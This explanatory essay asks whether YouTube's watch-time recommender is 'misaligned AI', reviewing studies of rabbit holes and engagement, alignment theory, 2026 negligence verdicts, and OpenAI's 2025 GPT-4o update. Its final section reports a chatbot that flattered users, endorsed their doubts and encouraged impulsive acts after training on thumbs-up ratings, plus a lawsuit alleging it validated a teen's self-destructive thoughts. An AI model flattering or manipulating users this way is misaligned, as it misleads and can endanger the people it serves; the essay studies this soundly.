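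The study broadly confirms YouTube's account of 2019. It also found that a visitor who started from news channels got conspiracy videos about one time in ten at the peak, not nine times in ten as Chaslot's early numbers might suggest. Chaslot nevertheless told Quartz in late 2019 that "there was no radical change", which is hard to reconcile with the fall he and his co-authors measured.

### Tests on real viewers

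Other researchers studied what people watch. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2021) used browsing records from 2016 to 2019. On average, people did not watch more radical videos over time or as a session went on, but the records did not include what YouTube had recommended to them. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used data from 1,181 Americans, collected between July and December 2020 by a browser extension that saved both the videos they opened and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke, and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The alternative group is broad, and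 Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time spent on it.

Chen and colleagues then defined a "rabbit hole" by four conditions and counted how many visits still qualified as they added each one.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
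| That channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

So the path that Chaslot warned about was rare in 2020. But 3% of the site's more than 250 million American users would be over 7 million people in about five months, which is not negligible. Still, following one such recommendation falls far short of being converted.

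The same data support what Chaslot says about hyper-engaged users. 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. These people watched a median of 29 hours of YouTube a week, compared with 12 minutes for all participants. But most had not come to these channels by accident. People who already subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of such channels, and heavy viewers tended to be people who had expressed hostility toward women in a survey two years earlier. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that YouTube's older system had helped form those attitudes before the survey.

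Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the system's influence from the viewer's own choices. They took Americans' viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022 and had logged-in programs replay them on YouTube in early 2023. Four programs watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One then continued with the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed only recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked from the sidebar at random, and the third picked from the home page at random.

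The researchers did this for 125 histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. On average, the programs that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the one that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When a program switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the home page.

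This is strong evidence that YouTube was not driving such viewers further right in 2023, but it is less informative about how they got that far right. The method infers people's preferences from what they watched, but some of that viewing came from recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped the preferences. Also, someone already watching the most partisan channels can hardly be sent anywhere more partisan. The 32 centrist histories are a better test of a push toward extremes, and the differences there were small.

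Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored whole channels by their politics, not by whether their videos were true, so a film about aliens building the pyramids could count as moderate. This may help explain why *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* reports a conflicting result. In its experiment, test accounts that were fed conspiracy videos quickly received a much larger share of conspiracy recommendations, and this pattern was significantly harder to reverse than to create. On this evidence, YouTube could still recommend many conspiracy videos to people who had started watching them, even if it seldom introduced them to newcomers.

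In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change opinions. They built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos. They altered YouTube's own recommendations to make some sets balanced and others politically slanted, then compared people who saw different sets. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Chaslot's feedback loop runs over months or years, so the experiments are evidence against quick conversion but provide little evidence about slow change.

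*Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024), from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, found that YouTube was still recommending health misinformation and videos of the misogynist influencer Andrew Tate to users whose interests were unrelated to either. None of these studies covers the custom feeds that YouTube announced in September 2026.

Chaslot's claim about extreme content is therefore most credible for the years when he first made it, but the evidence from those years is also the poorest. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 show no general drift toward radical videos, but they can't separate YouTube's influence from viewers' own choices. Outsiders can't recreate the old recommendation system, so they can't replay viewing histories on it to find out. For the years since, the evidence is against a general push toward extremes.

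### Engagement and what people say they want

The evidence is stronger for the claim that engagement differs from what users value. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested it on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they collected posts from the timelines of about 800 users. Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen some of the posts, and the others were the latest from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the posts without having to act on them.

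Among political posts, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the political posts chosen by the ranking made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall but not its choices of political posts, so engagement was a weak guide to what people wanted in general and a bad one in politics.

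Milli and colleagues also reordered the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have given people more posts they already agreed with. A company that followed Chaslot's advice and asked its users what they wanted could therefore create the filter bubbles he wanted to break.

Two other studies look at stated values, meaning what users say matters to them. In September 2025, researchers at Michigan, Stanford and MIT published *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, in which people set weights on values such as benevolence, tradition and power. Software judged how strongly each post expressed each value and ranked the feed to match the weights. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

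Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2026) studied 715 X users and 19 values in a *PNAS* paper. Stanford HAI reported a widening gap between X's feed and its users' concerns, apparently based on this research. That is close to what Chaslot would predict, since better data should make a system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

People's values are an awkward standard for judging a feed, though. Someone who values kindness may want to read about cruelty in order to oppose it, and a feed full of kind posts would serve that person badly. Milli's method of asking users about the posts themselves avoids this problem, so it is the more direct test.

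It is uncertain how much of this applies to YouTube. Twitter's ranking relied heavily on predicted likes, replies and reposts, and an angry reply takes a few seconds. Watch time requires a viewer to stay, so it should filter out some of the material that people react to and immediately dislike. YouTube's guide to recommendations also lists surveys and likes alongside average viewing time, and these may narrow the gap further. Politics is also a smaller part of YouTube than of Twitter. In Chen's data, 3.6% of the videos people watched came from mainstream news channels and another 3.5% from alternative and extremist channels. If the gap on YouTube were confined to politics, as it largely was in Milli's study, most viewing would be unaffected.

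But optimizing for watch time can cause problems that a study of short posts would miss, such as padded videos or a third hour of viewing that someone regrets the next morning. To measure these problems, researchers would have to rank the same videos by expected watch time and by viewers' later ratings, show each ranking to a different group, and ask both groups a day or a week later whether their time was well spent. YouTube already collects the viewing records and many of the ratings this experiment would need.

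## Is "misaligned AI" the right description?

Even if engagement is a poor guide to what people want, the software isn't necessarily misaligned. YouTube's engineers designed their system to maximize watch time, and it did. Critics of the label can also say that viewers chose the videos themselves, that a company can change its recommender whenever it likes, and that newer AI systems work too differently for the lesson to apply to them.

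### The system did what its owner asked

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

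They give an example of each kind of failure. Ted builds software to screen job applicants and leaves out race to avoid bias, but the software picks up on names and addresses and becomes biased anyway. That is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted didn't want the software to be biased. Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network, learns that it is greatly increasing political polarization, and leaves it running. That is a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal Mark gave it but harmed society.

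YouTube, as Chaslot describes it, looks most like Mark's network. The distinction between Mark's case and Ted's matters because better engineering would help Ted, while Mark's users need something that changes his incentives, such as laws, social norms or competition.

But the conflict between YouTube and its users is only part of the problem. Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three steps: working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the system, and having the system act on it. YouTube presented watch time as a sign of happier viewers and later added surveys. If it was sincere, it went wrong at the first two steps, and watch time was partly a failure of direct alignment as well.

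Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, modeled how much a company would lose by serving its users better. In their model, a platform repeatedly shows a user two items, and each time the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user, and picking neither is worth 0. Niche items are worth −1 to most users and a great deal to a few. For example, if one user in 100 is a fan, niche items are worth 99 to that user, so their average value across all users is zero.

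The number of picks reflects little of what the fan gains from niche items. By the paper's formulas, someone shown two popular items picks one about 84% of the time and gets a value of about 1.9 per step. Showing the fan niche items instead would raise the pick rate to nearly 100% and the value to about 99. Engagement would rise by less than a fifth, while the value would rise more than fiftyfold.

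When fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items at all. Besbes and colleagues compared this policy with one that starts by showing one item of each kind, and then goes back to popular items for users who don't seem to be fans. The results depend on how much the company cares about the future:

| Weight on each step relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
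|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

On these figures, a patient company that maximizes engagement hurts its users for almost no gain, which looks more like a mistake than a conflict of interest. The mistake is easy to make because a company that judged the second policy by its first step would see engagement fall by a tenth and reject it.

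The model leaves out most of what worries Chaslot, though. Its users always pick what is best for them, so nobody watches a film and regrets it. They lose only by never discovering things they would have loved. In the simulation that Russell worked on, where engagement came from changing people's tastes, protecting users reduced engagement much more than it does for a patient company in this model. So a company could probably help people discover more while losing little engagement, but it would lose a lot by holding back material that keeps them watching.

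Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, built the conflict of interest into the model. Simulated users play a game with their neighbors in a network. Two cooperators gain a point each and two defectors gain nothing, but a defector who meets a cooperator gains two points while the cooperator loses one. Users tend to copy neighbors who score well, and a user stuck with a defector can ask the recommender for a new partner. Engagement is the number of changes of partner, and the measure of social good is the share of cooperators at the end. A recommender that supplies good partners soon stops generating engagement, because users no longer ask for new ones.

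Recommenders trained to maximize engagement left few cooperators in every setting except the one with 30 users, where about half ended up cooperating. Carvalho concludes that engagement maximizers generally do worse than recommenders trained to increase cooperation, "but not always". This is close to what we would expect from the model's definition of engagement. That definition fits a dating app, which loses customers when they are happy, better than it fits YouTube, where a satisfied viewer may come back.

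Carvalho's test of competition is more informative. In it, 1,000 users could switch recommenders by copying better-off neighbors. A recommender that suggested only cooperators grew from 10% of users to more than half, even when the other 90% started with a stand-in for an engagement maximizer that suggested partners at random. The stand-in could not spread from 10% when the other users had a simple local rule. Real engagement maximizers did spread, so Carvalho infers that they must have used other strategies. One possibility Carvalho raises is a "bait-and-switch", in which a recommender serves people well until it dominates and then exploits them.

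### Where two juries placed the blame

Courts have now considered who is responsible when a product succeeds at holding people's attention. Newsday (2026) reported that on March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or operating their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley in court, began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and that they knew their platforms could be dangerous to minors but failed to warn adequately.

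The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

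In Los Angeles, Kaley's lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content she watched, because of Section 230, the law that Chaslot wants to stop protecting recommendations. The verdict therefore supports the complaint that companies build products to hold people longer than is good for them, but it has no bearing on whether YouTube promoted conspiracy theories. It also fits the idea of social misalignment well, because the jury blamed the companies that built and ran the software, and nobody had to show that it malfunctioned.

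YouTube's share of the blame is more doubtful. The company argued that it is more like television than social media, and its records showed that Kaley had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. Two of the 12 jurors sided with the companies throughout.

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction* covers the start of another trial in October. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Newsday that the companies would probably have to lose their appeals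 and more test cases before they changed their platforms much.

### Users chose what they watched

A company can answer that it only gives people what they pick. Someone who worked on Netflix's recommender made a good case for this in a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's 2019 post, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. If Netflix followed their stated preferences and more of them canceled, the commenter asked, would that mean they truly preferred not to have Netflix? The commenter did not know how to measure whether a recommender was aligned with its users.

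Another commenter suggested, as a minimal test, that a system is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. The commenter had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more time on the site than the commenter wanted. Chaslot hid his own recommendations for much the same reason.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks it is a mistake to blame rabbit holes on YouTube's algorithm alone or on users' natural behavior alone. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that such effects emerge from people and algorithms together, as traffic jams emerge from drivers and roads. Adding a road can slow everyone down even when the drivers haven't changed and nothing is wrong with the road.

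Narayanan illustrates this with a simulation of a post spreading as people share it. Making each user 10% less likely to see the post hardly affects its reach, but making them 20% less likely cuts its reach tenfold. Users are equally willing to share the post in both cases. A company can therefore greatly change a post's reach without anyone's tastes changing, which is a good reason not to treat a video's popularity as a measure of what the public likes. The simulation applies less directly to YouTube, where recommendations matter more than sharing. Narayanan also says that researchers are not close to fully observing and explaining these feedback loops.

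*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes an experiment called MusicLab that found something similar with real people. Participants judged unknown artists' songs, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got ahead early were more visible and so gained more downloads. Popularity varied widely between identical settings, and a song's quality was a poor guide to it. The experiment had no system for predicting anyone's tastes, so even a plain chart influences the choices it is supposed to record.

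This supports Chaslot's reply that the algorithm is "not a flat mirror". If people click partly because they trust YouTube to have chosen well, a click reflects the recommendation as well as the viewer's taste, and a system that learns from clicks is partly learning from its own earlier choices.

Lerman adds that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so a system trained to predict behavior will favor them. She calls the result "functional misalignment," meaning that systems work as designed but optimize signals that diverge from what people value. This seems to me the most accurate available label for watch time, because it describes the gap without suggesting that the software broke or had plans of its own.

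Users might be able to close the gap by choosing more carefully. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to open a video and whose impulsive side decides how long to watch. Suppose she watches tempting videos for 30 minutes and useful ones for 10. If she opens everything, an algorithm that maximizes minutes will show her the tempting ones. For it to show her useful videos instead, she has to open fewer than one in three of the tempting ones, so that they average less than 10 minutes each time they appear.

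Each time she refuses a video, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. In the model, this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the necessary horizon can be long. The other users end up serving the algorithm's objective. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click that does nothing else, greatly shortens that horizon because she no longer has to stop watching to show what she wants. YouTube's new custom feeds may have a similar effect. Nobody has measured real users' horizons, but the model explains how people can choose every video freely and still get a feed they don't want.

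### A recommender does not resist correction

Chaslot's case can be seen as an ordinary story about a company and its product rather than a case of misaligned AI. Many worries about advanced AI concern systems that might hide their aims or prevent people from changing them, and a recommender does neither. When YouTube decided in 2019 to recommend fewer conspiracy videos, recommendations of those videos fell within months.

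*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) examines how companies make such corrections. Designers notice a problem, such as clickbait, and define it. They collect examples that people have labeled, train software to recognize more of them, and adjust the rankings. Facebook, for instance, first used simple measures, such as how long people spent on a page after clicking, and later trained software on headlines that people had labeled as clickbait.

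This works, but Stray and colleagues call it fundamentally reactive. Companies fix one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and each fix can take months or years. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect people like themselves. A correction can also cause another problem that is harder to measure. For example, replacing clicks with time spent as the metric may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is roughly how Chaslot describes YouTube's history. Nothing in the software prevented a correction, but the company took years to see what was wrong and had a financial reason not to look.

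Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the paper, treats recommenders and advanced AI as versions of one problem. In both cases, someone has to turn complicated and conflicting wishes into something a machine can optimize. The paper defines value alignment as making an AI system's behavior match the values of those it acts for. For a recommender, that means users, designers and society as a whole.

Because of this resemblance, Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders are a good place to practice for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks. Billions of users supply feedback, so researchers could quickly learn which methods work. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to manipulate recommenders, which tests the systems' robustness better than any team a company could hire. And a recommender that understood a goal such as "become more physically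 fit" would need to learn human values from ordinary language.

Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the larger alignment problem. They presented the number as very speculative, and Vendrov said he had very low confidence that such figures meant anything. They also thought success could be dangerous, because people who came to trust well-behaved recommenders might hand over more decisions to stronger systems on which the same methods would fail.

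A commenter named Rohin objected that the post had hardly any evidence of harm from recommenders. The writers accepted this and added a correction in 2021. Rohin also argued that anyone mainly concerned about advanced AI should work on whatever helps most with that, and he doubted that this would be work on recommenders.

The participants then disagreed about whether recommenders plan. One side said that those trained by reinforcement learning, a small but growing share, could already carry out complex new sequences of actions toward a goal. The other replied that most such systems are better described as repeating what worked before. If the second view is right, working on recommenders gives people practice in specifying what people want, but almost no practice in supervising a system that can work around its supervisors.

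Korinek and Balwit list three developments that make alignment more important: people delegate more often, the stakes rise, and oversight gets harder. Recommenders already resemble more advanced systems in the first respect and largely in the third, since they make billions of choices that nobody reviews. But someone at YouTube could always change the ranking, so we can learn little from this case about systems that nobody can change.

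### Testing the lesson on a chatbot

YouTube's system ranks videos that other people made, while a chatbot writes its own replies. OpenAI unintentionally tested the comparison between them in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

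OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

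A second signal can reverse a choice, as in this invented example. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest reply wins. If ratings make up 40% of the score, the honest reply gets (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.68 and the flattering one gets (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.72, so training favors flattery even though nobody asked for it.

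OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

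Chaslot's point that people's immediate reactions are a poor proxy for what is good for them also applies to chatbots, which are a very different kind of system. But OpenAI's case also counts against his suggestion that YouTube learn from likes, since a thumbs-up is a like and a chatbot can earn one by telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the feedback buttons.

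"Misaligned" also fits GPT-4o better than it fits YouTube. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery, so the model was failing its owner as well as its users. Its flattery was therefore a failure of direct alignment, as with Ted's screening software, and this may be why OpenAI acted within days.

Whether companies will make engagement itself the target for chatbots is a separate question. OpenAI doesn't list time spent among the training signals in its account, but it says it looks at "usage patterns" when it tests a new version on users. If heavier use counts in a version's favor, engagement can influence which model people get even if no model is trained on it directly.

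Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that friendliness drives engagement and revenue for chatbots just as it does for social media. It cites an August 2025 lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts to keep him engaged. OpenAI's account of the April update neither confirms nor rules out that the product had this purpose.

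That same month OpenAI released GPT-5, which had a noticeably cooler tone. Users objected so strongly that the company partly restored the previous model within 24 hours. Some may have lost a companion they valued, and others a habit they would have been better off without. Nobody can tell which from the complaints alone. OpenAI faced the same problem the Netflix employee had described, because users were asking for the product that its makers had reason to think was worse for them.
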